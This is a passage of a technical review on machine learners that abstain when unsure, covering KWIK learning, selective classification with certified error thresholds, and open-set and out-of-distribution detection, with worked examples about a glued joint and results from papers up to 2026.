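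The margin γ guarantees that some volume of correct weight vectors always remains, which limits how often the learner can shrink the region of candidates. In d dimensions, with k mistakes allowed, the number of abstentions grows as R^(1/k) log R, where R = ((1 + γ/√d)/(γ/√d))^d. With ten dimensions and a margin of 0.1, this is about 1,100 abstentions for ten mistakes and 37,000 for five, ignoring a constant factor. The margin also prevents an adversary from defeating the learner by choosing examples ever closer to the boundary, as it can with continuous thresholds.

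### Letting the truth lie outside the class

These results still assume that some rule in the class is correct. Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that forbidding mistakes makes no sense without this assumption.

Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the truth to differ from some rule in the class on at most l inputs. Even one exception can make the number of abstentions unlimited. Suppose the class contains only the rule "the joint always holds", and the joint fails at one unknown temperature. A learner that may make no mistakes must abstain on every new temperature, because any of them might be the exception.

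More generally, when the target may have up to l exceptions to a rule in the class, a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain without limit. If the learner is allowed k mistakes, where k is at least l, a finite class H needs at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)) mistakes and abstentions together, where e is about 2.72. For a million rules and three exceptions, this limit is about 11 million if the learner may make three mistakes and about 1,600 if it may make five. The designer has to know l in advance and accept at least that many mistakes. The glue that cracks anywhere below 0.1 violates the assumption that exceptions are limited to l, because it differs on infinitely many inputs from every threshold that fits the tests.

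Another response is to give up absolute guarantees. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an abstention. The paper makes both penalties finite, drops the assumption that the truth is in the class, and bounds the learner's regret, which is how much its total penalty exceeds that of the best available strategy. This guarantee is weak if that strategy is bad.

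Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, stay closer to the original game. In their agnostic version of KWIK, even the best rule in the class may miss the true values by some amount, called the approximation error, and the learner's answers need to be accurate only within a tolerance that accounts for it. They proved that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, so an agent can explore systematically with a model that is only roughly right. They also found that learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even on simple problems.

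*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the slowdown as a severe limitation. According to the agenda, even linear rules may require a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions. But if the true rule is exactly linear and the labels have no noise, d labels are enough for d dimensions.

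A construction in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) helps to explain the jump. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. In d dimensions, one can choose about e^(d/128) vectors of length 1 so that the dot product of any two lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Suppose the true value is 1 on one of these vectors and 0 on all the others. The linear rule whose weights equal that one vector gives exactly 1 there and between −0.25 and 0.25 on the others, so it is always within 0.25 of the true value.

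A KWIK learner whose answers must be accurate to better than 0.5 has to output ⊥ on every new vector, because however many zeros it has observed, the next vector might be the special one. There are about six million vectors with 2,000 dimensions and about 37 trillion with 4,000. Lattimore and colleagues apply the construction to a learner that searches for the best of many actions, which must try about half of them on average. The set of vectors isn't especially contrived, since random directions have a reasonable chance of working.

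Lattimore and colleagues also show how to avoid needing exponentially many queries. Roughly d log log d queries are enough if the learner accepts an error of about √d times the approximation error. With 2,000 dimensions and an approximation error of 0.001, about 16,000 queries are enough to find an action within 0.13 of the best. However, this learner chooses which actions to query, whereas a KWIK learner has to take the inputs it receives. Exponentially many queries are also unnecessary when inputs are random and only the average error counts. The need for them comes from requiring accuracy on every input, which is the property that makes KWIK attractive for safety.

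### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues used KWIK as a model for a problem they call inductive ambiguity identification. They want a learner to detect when its training data don't determine which concept its designers intended, and to ask a human only in those cases.

A parable that Dreyfus and Dreyfus recounted in 1992 illustrates the problem. The US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well with little data. The researchers then discovered that the network had learned to recognize brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day.

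It is doubtful that this ever happened. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls the story an old fable and says it "supposedly" took place. In its version, the network had to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest, and the other photographs showed the same place without tanks. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story that Tom Dietterich told them about his own laboratory. A classifier distinguished types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

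A KWIK learner could avoid the tank error if its hypothesis class contained both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness". The two hypotheses would disagree on a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, so the learner would output ⊥. If the class contained only rules about brightness, the learner would have no reason to output ⊥.

Arbital argues that asking about borderline cases could make matters worse. A learner that has settled on brightness might show the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, not knowing what the learner is doing, says that none of them are tanks. The learner then concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks, which is a more precise version of the wrong concept. *Reliable prediction* mentions a partial remedy in which the learner may only ask questions drawn from a realistic model of the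 inputs. This would prevent the random pixels but wouldn't supply the missing hypothesis.

Arbital suggests looking for that hypothesis by blocking the concept the learner has found and checking whether the learner can find a different one in the same data. Another suggestion is to generate new examples of the learned concept and test whether a second program can tell them from the real training examples. It could do so if the new examples were bright pictures without tanks. Neither method is guaranteed to work.

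One commenter on the Arbital page doubts that learning is the difficult part. The commenter argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict how a human would respond to the two candidate concepts, so the real task is to make the system care about the answer. A reply points out that this doesn't work if the system is still learning what a "user" is or what a user wants, because it would need to know that before it could ask the question. This objection seems right for the earliest concepts a system learns, but weaker for later ones.

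Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that KWIK is far from solving their problem. Efficient algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions, and the guarantees hold only if the class contains a correct hypothesis. They would like a learner to detect when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model, and to flag its predictions as unreliable. Standard KWIK works against this because it sets a fixed limit on abstentions. The world may also change in response to the learner. For instance, once a tank detector is in use, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks as American ones.

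### A grain of truth in the prior

Another suggestion in the agenda is a learner that holds one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, instead of representing ambiguity as disagreement among separate hypotheses. This distribution would only need to contain "a grain of truth". Jessica Taylor sketched a version of this idea in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

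The learner has a prior Q, a probability distribution over all the ways of labeling the inputs. It doesn't know the "true" prior P, but the assumption is that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/K for every labeling f and some fixed number K. This makes Q a mixture in which P has a share of 1/K and the rest can be anything. The goal is to classify almost as well, on average over P, as a learner that knew P from the start. Taylor reported initial results suggesting that a learner can do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behavior in some settings, such as online supervised learning, but gave no limit on the number of queries.

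The number of abstentions can be bounded in the simplest case, where P puts all its weight on one correct rule and the labels are free of noise. The assumption then requires only that Q give this rule a probability of at least 1/K. For each input, the learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving rules that predict each label. A label with a weight below 1/K can't be correct, so the learner abstains only when both labels have at least that much. Each abstention removes a weight of at least 1/K, so the learner makes no mistakes and abstains at most K − 1 times, even if the class is infinite. In general no learner can do better, because with a uniform prior over a lock's codes, K equals the number of codes.

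K can be very large. Many broad priors halve a rule's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. A 30-bit rule then has a probability of about one in a billion, and the learner may need to abstain about a billion times. Sayedi and colleagues' argument still works if prior weights replace the counts of rules, and allowing five mistakes lowers the limit to 192 abstentions. The learner would again need to see the label after every answer.

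This version improves on standard KWIK because the designer doesn't have to list a small class that contains the truth. But the prior Q must still give the truth some weight. If Q covers only thresholds, it gives no weight to glue that is brittle in the cold, so no value of K works. A prior broad enough to cover everything would satisfy the assumption, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could compute with the full distribution, and an approximation might give the truth no weight.

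More recent work limits the adversary instead. *Smoothed* adversaries, for example, can't concentrate their inputs on an arbitrarily small region, so they can't keep choosing inputs from a shrinking gap between two thresholds. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) generalizes this approach and characterizes which restrictions on the input distribution make a class learnable. For linear classifiers and several other natural classes, the learner doesn't need to be given the restriction in advance. But the guarantees are about regret, and the learner never abstains. Other recent models keep abstention and let an adversary insert inputs into an otherwise random stream.

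A smoothness restriction on the inputs is plausible when nature supplies them, but much harder to justify when an optimizer does, because an optimizer may put all its choices at a single point.

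## Selective classification: fewer answers, fewer errors

Selective classification has no adversary. The learner trains on a random sample of labelled inputs and then stops learning. All later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. The learner may keep abstaining indefinitely, and nobody has to supply the answers it withholds. A classifier that always sends one scan in ten to a radiologist can still be useful to a hospital if its answers on the other nine are reliable.

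### The price of an abstention

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for an abstention. Let p be the probability of the most probable label for a given input. Answering with that label has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the learner should answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, from Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. No other rule has a lower average penalty, because this one chooses the option with the lower expected penalty on every input. With two possible labels, p is never below 0.5, so a learner should always answer if the penalty for abstaining is more than 0.5.

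Suppose the quality of the glue varies, so that joints always hold at temperatures up to 0.3, always fail from 0.7, and in between hold with a probability that falls linearly from 1 to 0. Temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If c = 0.2, the learner answers only when one outcome has a probability above 0.8. It predicts "holds" below 0.38 and "fails" above 0.62, and outputs ⊥ on the 24% of inputs in between. It is wrong on 1.6% of all inputs, so its average loss is 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.064. A learner that always answers is wrong on 10% of inputs, so its average loss is 0.1.

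Coverage is the share of inputs that the learner answers, here 76%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 1.6/76, or 2.1%. Changing c changes both numbers, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. For the variable glue, some of its points are:

| Cost of abstaining | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.6% |
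| 0.2 | 76% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% |

Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rates alone. If c rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the learner starts to answer inputs on which it is wrong about 20% of the time. The drop in the abstention rate is the share of inputs it newly answers, so adding up the errors from each small increase in c gives the total error rate without labelled test data.

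That calculation, like the rule itself, needs correct probabilities, though not exact ones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The learner's estimate does have to fall on the correct side of 0.8, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. If a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to labels that are correct only 70% of the time, it will answer at an average cost of 0.3 when abstaining would have cost 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

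The cost c can also be hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a handover is compared with a mistake. An engineer can instead set a limit on selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. For the variable glue, a limit of 2.1% again gives 76% coverage.

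### Answering only where every surviving rule agrees

If the labels are free of noise and the true rule is in the hypothesis class, the learner can aim for a selective risk of exactly zero. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses the consistent selective strategy. Like the enumeration algorithm for KWIK learning, this strategy answers only where every hypothesis in the version space agrees, but it does not learn from the inputs it abstains on.

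Like that algorithm, it makes no errors because the true rule is always among the surviving rules. No strategy that is certain to avoid errors can cover more. When two surviving rules disagree on an input, either could be the true one, so any answer could be wrong.

For a threshold and n random training inputs, the expected share of abstentions is about 2/(n + 1). We can see this by drawing n + 1 inputs and picking one at random as the new input, with the rest as the training sample. The learner abstains only if no training input lies between the new input and the true threshold. Only the nearest input on each side of the threshold meets this condition. Each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of an abstention is at most 2/(n + 1). It is slightly lower because all the inputs sometimes fall on the same side.

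With 99 training inputs the learner abstains on about 2% of new ones, whatever the distribution and wherever the threshold lies.

Other classes need far more data. For a finite class H, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage after n examples is at least 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rules, 95% coverage and 99% confidence, this requires about 14,000 examples. An ordinary learner that always answers needs about 230 to get its error rate below 5% with the same confidence, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of |H|. They also prove that their bound is tight up to constant factors for rules that each accept a single input, like the lock with one correct code.

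For some infinite classes, the guaranteed coverage drops to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with straight lines in the plane, a class with VC dimension 3. The inputs lie on two short arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line runs between them, so one arc is positive and the other negative. Because the arcs are curved, a straight line can separate any new point on the positive arc from all the training points on that arc, and the arcs are shaped so that this line doesn't cross the negative one. The line fits every training label but classifies the new point as negative, while the true line classifies it as positive, so the learner abstains.

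The same argument works for every new point on either arc and for any finite sample. A learner that must be certain of every answer it gives therefore has zero coverage here, although an ordinary learner's error rate goes to zero as the sample grows. This construction is a worst case, and coverage can be much better for other distributions. If the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage approaches 100% as the sample grows. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions rises.

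They also found a way to apply the strategy to linear classifiers without listing the version space. The learner adds the new input to its training data with one label and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes, then repeats the check with the other label instead. It abstains if both labels work and otherwise gives the one that does.

Random training inputs at least tend to reveal when the true rule is outside the class. Suppose the glue cracks below 0.1 and also fails from 0.5 upwards. If temperatures are spread evenly, 44 training inputs have only a 1% chance of all missing the region below 0.1. Once the sample includes a failure in that region and a joint that held at a higher temperature, the version space is empty.

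A learner with an empty version space has no rule to answer with. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore design a learner that instead matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs it abstains on shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which is often computationally infeasible, so in practice they use an approximation.

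A learner that matches the best rule still doesn't protect the user from the brittle glue. The best thresholds here all lie near 0.5, so it would answer at 0.05 and be wrong.

### Certifying a neural network's confidence

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a large set of photographs, so Geifman and El-Yaniv start from one trained network and a score that ranks its answers by confidence. Their preferred score is the network's largest softmax output. These outputs are positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1, and people often read them as probabilities. The method uses them only to rank answers, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities.

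The engineer chooses a limit on selective risk, such as 2%, and a permitted probability of failure, δ. The algorithm then sorts a fresh set of labelled images by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted images and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors would be δ. For example, if a threshold accepts 1,000 images without an error and δ = 0.001, the bound b solves (1 − b)^1000 = 0.001, which gives b = 0.7%. Because the search tries several thresholds, the algorithm divides δ among them.

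Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and a similar number to test it, with δ = 0.001. With the ResNet-50 network, they certified an error rate of at most 2% at 26% coverage, 5% at 49% and 10% at 65%. When an answer counted as correct if the true category was among the network's five best guesses, the 2% limit allowed 59% coverage. The measured error stayed below the certified bound in every case they reported.

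These results are old, and recent work doesn't report certified coverage on ImageNet in the same form. The closest comparison is in *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), which used a newer network called EVA. EVA has an error rate of 16% on ImageNet without abstaining, whereas the ResNet-50 of 2017 had to skip 4% of images to reach 25%. *Know When to Abstain* reports the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, which was 3.32% when answers were ranked by the largest softmax output and 2.33% when they were ranked by the gap between the network's two highest raw scores. It fell to 2.26% when the ranking also used a measure of whether an image resembled training images that the network had labelled correctly or ones it had got wrong.

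A classifier that ranks its answers poorly must decline more inputs to reach the same error rate. If a classifier is right on 84% of inputs and its score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 84% of inputs without an error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the gap between real classifiers and this ideal to noisy labels, models that are too simple, poor ranking, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift.

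Adjusting a network's confidence to better match its accuracy does little to close the gap. If the adjustment keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, the classifier accepts the same inputs at any coverage. The most common method, temperature scaling, can change the order slightly, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on the CIFAR-100 image collection it left the gap largely unchanged. Combining five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most.

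*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is a small study of certified thresholds, using one network trained once on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold and a 5% error limit, the best score accepted 85% of test images, and 2% of those answers were wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv had reached 96% coverage under the same limit with a network of similar accuracy. They set the threshold with about 5,000 images, which probably explains most of the difference. With only 250 images, two of the five scores in *ShiftGuard* had no threshold that could be certified at the 5% limit.

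*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies the same two measures to language models that check scientific claims, and finds that abstaining at low confidence cut errors substantially.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal prediction sets thresholds from labelled examples too, but its guarantee is an average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives the general form, in which n labelled examples are used to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next example at or below α. The expectation is over all n + 1 examples, so it averages over the samples the engineer might have drawn as well as over new inputs. An engineer with an unlucky sample may get a threshold whose error rate stays above α for as long as the system runs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the probability of this to δ. Selective classification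 also needs a correction, because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among the remaining answers if it removes mostly correct ones. Angelopoulos therefore loosens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the threshold changes when one example is left out.

An average guarantee is weak when a single error can be catastrophic. If 1% of scans show a rare tumour, a classifier can miss every one of them and still have an overall error rate of 1%. The engineer could count only the catastrophic errors and demand a much smaller α, but that takes a lot of data. The standard conformal algorithm assumes the worst possible loss on the next example, so it can't certify a risk of one in a million with fewer than 999,999 labelled examples. The guarantee for a certified threshold is also an average over inputs, and Gogulapati states that it doesn't apply to individual images.

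Chow's rule does limit the risk on each input, since it abstains whenever the probability of error is c or more. But this limit holds only if the learner has the true probabilities, which neither conformal prediction nor a certified threshold provides.

### When the inputs change

Suppose the factory with the variable glue starts running all its machines at temperatures between 0.35 and 0.38. The glue hasn't changed, and the learner still applies Chow's rule with c = 0.2 and correct probabilities. It now answers every time, and its selective risk rises from 2.1% to about 16%, because all the inputs fall where its answers are least reliable. An optimizer searching for the hottest accepted temperature would choose one just below 0.38, where almost one joint in five fails.

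Real networks' confidence scores may become misleading when the data shift away from what the networks were trained on. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on cancer-detection tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would allow. They conclude that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs" and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

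Heng and Soh's results are somewhat more encouraging about the ranking. Their best score for EVA had an average selective risk of 2.26% on ordinary ImageNet images, which rose to 5.12% when they mixed in corrupted images and 5.45% with sketches. They also computed a version of this risk that adjusts for the classifier's overall error rate, where 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means no better than never abstaining. The adjusted risk barely changed, from 0.155 on ordinary images to 0.143 with corrupted images and 0.172 with sketches. The score therefore still ranked predictions about as well, and most of the extra risk came from the network making more mistakes.

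The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Rabanser and Papernot measure the absolute gap, which can grow simply because the classifier makes more errors. But even a good ranking doesn't preserve the error guarantee, because the engineer chose the threshold by counting errors on the old inputs, and it may let through many more errors on the new ones. To restore the guarantee, the engineer needs labelled examples from the new distribution. Both studies mainly concern familiar classes whose appearance has changed. When an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, every answer the network can give is wrong.

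The consistent selective strategy handles distribution shift much better as long as the true rule is in the class, because a shift can then reduce its coverage but can't cause an error. If the factory moves all its machines into the gap between the tested temperatures, the learner stops answering. With the brittle glue, though, a move to colder temperatures could make every answer wrong.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that any guarantee under arbitrary shift must either assume some structure or let the learner withhold some answers. A fixed confidence threshold withholds answers, but it doesn't account for how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Methods for arbitrary test inputs can't rely on the network's confidence alone to decide where to abstain.

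## Open-set recognition: inputs of a kind never seen in training

In open-set recognition, the learner must name an input's class if the training data included that class, and output "unknown" otherwise. Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term that also covers shifts that leave the classes unchanged, such as a change from photographs to sketches.

### Why an ordinary classifier accepts everything

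An image classifier computes a score (a logit) for each known class. Softmax then converts the scores v₁, …, v_N into probabilities, using P(j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N)). "None of these" has no score, so the probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 10 for "cat" and 7 for "dog" give 95% and 5%, and so do scores of 3 and 0, even if scores that low mean the image resembles neither animal.

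Unknown inputs may not produce low confidence, so a confidence threshold may not reject them. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) point out in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that a linear classifier divides space in two and labels even points very far from any training example. In their illustration, a boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, and a raccoon falls on the dog side because nothing limits how far the "dog" label extends.

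Confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. Suppose the "dog" score exceeds the "bird" score by twice the distance from the boundary between the two classes. A photograph one unit into the dog side gets an 88% probability of being a dog, and one five units in gets 99.995%, even if no dog in the training data was more than two units from the boundary.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues use "open space" for the region far from the training data, where the learner has no good basis for assigning a label. They define the open space risk of a rule f as the share of its accepted region that lies in open space:

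R_O(f) = (volume of open space that f accepts) / (total volume that f accepts)

They measure the volumes inside a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, which keeps the volumes finite. A rule could lower this risk, R_O, by accepting very little, so they minimize R_O + λR_E, where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

For the glued joint, suppose open space means any temperature more than 0.05 away from the successful tests at 0.2 and 0.35. A threshold of 0.525 accepts a range of length 0.525, of which 0.325 is open space, so its risk is 62%. A rule that accepts only temperatures from 0.2 to 0.35 has a risk of 33%. It also rejects 0.05, where the glue is brittle, even though nobody gave the learner a hypothesis about brittleness.

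Scheirer and colleagues propose the 1-vs-set machine, which produces rules of this kind. It starts with a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. It then adds a second, parallel boundary beyond the positive examples and moves both boundaries to balance training errors against open space risk. With a single feature, such as temperature, the accepted region is an interval.

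With more features, the region between the boundaries extends without limit in the directions parallel to them. Suppose two features describe each animal, all known dogs lie within a disc of radius 1, and we measure areas inside a circle of radius 100. A single boundary through the middle accepts about 15,700 square units, while a strip of width 2 accepts only about 400, though more than 99% of the strip is open space. To bound the accepted region in every direction, a rule has to limit how far an accepted input can be from the known examples.

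### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applies such a limit to an already trained neural network. Its method, OpenMax, replaces softmax and adds an "unknown" class. OpenMax treats the network's list of raw scores for an image as a point in space. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, usually produces high scores for other sharks too, moderate ones for whales and very low ones for baseballs, so the points for images of one class tend to lie near one another.

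To prepare, OpenMax uses only training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, it averages these images' lists of scores to get a typical point, then measures how far each image lies from that point. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve converts an image's distance from the typical point into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

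For a new image, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest scores and computes an outlier probability for each. It then moves part of each class's score to "unknown". The part it moves is the outlier probability times a factor that falls with rank: 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the second, and so on down to 0 for the tenth. (The printed formula reverses the effect of distance, but the paper's description gives this version.) Suppose only two of 1,000 classes have scores above zero:

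| Class | Original score | Outlier probability | Part moved | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead | 10 | 0.8 | 72% | 2.8 |
| Great white | 6 | 0.5 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | 9.6 |

Softmax would have given "hammerhead" a probability of 94%, but after the change the same formula gives "unknown" a probability of 93%. OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

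Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network. The test set had 50,000 images from the network's 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which a search had constructed to get high scores while looking like nothing in particular. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without a threshold.

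Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of scores. Two very different images can have similar scores, so a bounded region of scores may still contain an unlimited variety of images. They acknowledge that the method is unlikely to reject a close variant of a known class, such as an unfamiliar species of shark, because its scores resemble those of the sharks in the training data.

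### Better classifiers reject more unknowns

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. They trained classifiers on some of the classes in standard image collections and used the remaining classes as unknowns. They measured rejection by AUROC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across small benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

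On ImageNet, the correlation across different kinds of network was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99. Vaze and colleagues then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training and more varied images, and used its highest logit as the score. This method beat the best specialized methods on four of six benchmarks.

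They suggest that more accurate networks are also better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This explanation is incomplete because calibration concerns only the known classes. A network can be perfectly calibrated on dogs and birds and still classify a raccoon as a dog with complete confidence.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose more specifically that a detector using the highest logit responds mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A network learns features that respond to patterns in its training images, and each logit is a weighted sum of these features. On their account, an object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features and gets lower logits.

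Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes of object. They blurred the objects in the photographs, leaving the backgrounds sharp, to find which features responded to the objects themselves. They then tested it on 857 images from seven new classes. Nearly all the variation in how novel these images appeared came from features that normally add to a known class's score when its object is present.

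The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than chance. It also predicts that training on more classes will help, because the network then learns more specific features. With ten known classes and ten unknown ones, adding 80 other classes to the training data raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

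Their remaining prediction has held up less well. They expected the highest logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each known class, and it did, by 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But newer versions of the distance method, which first scale every feature vector to the same length, are now among the best detectors. This suggests that the early distance methods failed partly for technical reasons. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since distance from known classes can also measure a lack of familiarity.

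Suppose a factory inspects teddy bears with such a detector, and one bear has a needle sticking out of it. The ears, fur and eyes activate the usual features, so the logit for "teddy bear" stays high. Dietterich and Guyer predict that a new object will go undetected when a familiar one appears in the same image. They suggest first finding the separate objects and then scoring each one. This would help only if the first step recognized the needle as an object.

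The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found gives little reason to expect a more accurate classifier to detect the needle. Their unknown images showed objects from new classes rather than known objects with something added. A better classifier might recognize the bear even more confidently and accept the picture with a higher score.

OpenMax might do somewhat better, because it checks the whole pattern of scores. Bendale and Boult describe a photograph of a lizard and a jeep for which OpenMax rejected the label "lizard", although it accepted each object when they cropped the image around it. But the network had been trained on both classes, so the jeep changed the scores. An addition that activates none of the learned features would leave the scores unchanged.

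### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) extends work from 2022 on whether any algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs. Fang and Li apply the PAC framework to a learner that trains only on known classes but must also handle unknown ones. They prove that learning is impossible in several settings and identify conditions, some realistic, under which it is possible.

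A simple case shows how learning can fail. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, and half of all test inputs are unknown and fall evenly within one tenth of the line. Someone who knew which tenth could reject every input in it and be wrong on only 5% of test inputs, the known ones in that tenth. But the learner's training data contain only known inputs, so they are the same whichever tenth it is. If the learner rejects nothing, it is wrong on every unknown input, and if it rejects everything, it is wrong on every known input, so its error rate is 50% either way. Rejecting only part of the line still gives an error rate of at least 50% for some choice of tenth, and more examples of known inputs don't help.

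The learner therefore needs an assumption about where unknown inputs can appear. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that whether OOD detection is learnable also depends on the definition of "learnable". Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is large enough for every case the theory allows, while non-uniform learnability lets the required size depend on the case. They prove that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition, and give algorithms for the learnable cases.

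For example, suppose unknown inputs always stay at least some distance g from known ones, but the learner doesn't know g. The learner can reject any input that is farther than some threshold from every training example, and slowly lower the threshold as the sample grows. This eventually works for any g above zero, because the threshold falls below g while new examples fill the gaps between known inputs. But a smaller g requires more examples, and an engineer who doesn't know g can't tell from the training data whether the sample is large enough.

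### Results from 2026

Researchers often judge detectors by FPR@95, which has two definitions. Under the first, they set the detector to accept 95% of known inputs and report the share of unknown inputs it also accepts. Under the second, they set it to reject 95% of unknown inputs and report the share of known inputs it wrongly rejects. Lower is better under both, but the two scores aren't interchangeable.

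In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared 16 detectors on four small benchmarks, with each set to catch 95% of unknowns. The best wrongly rejected 48% of known images on average. Thresholding the largest softmax probability, one of the oldest methods, rejected 51%. Results varied widely between benchmarks. A method that compares each image with its nearest training examples rejected 15% of known images on handwritten digits but 69% on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

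A detector's performance also depends on the network it is used with. In tests on ImageNet, a detector called SCALE rejected 38% of known images with one network and 90% with another. Detectors are also much weaker against inputs found by search. An attacker who knew how TriScore worked could make 86–99% of images both misclassified and accepted.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses the version that accepts 95% of known images. Its benchmark consists of 655 photographs of objects from 522 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. ImageNet's makers had wrongly assigned each photograph to one of the 1,000 classes. For example, they had labelled a fish called a Denison barb as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks and reported the best result for each network. The table gives the results for three of these networks.

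| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on known classes | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 90.1% | 64.4% |

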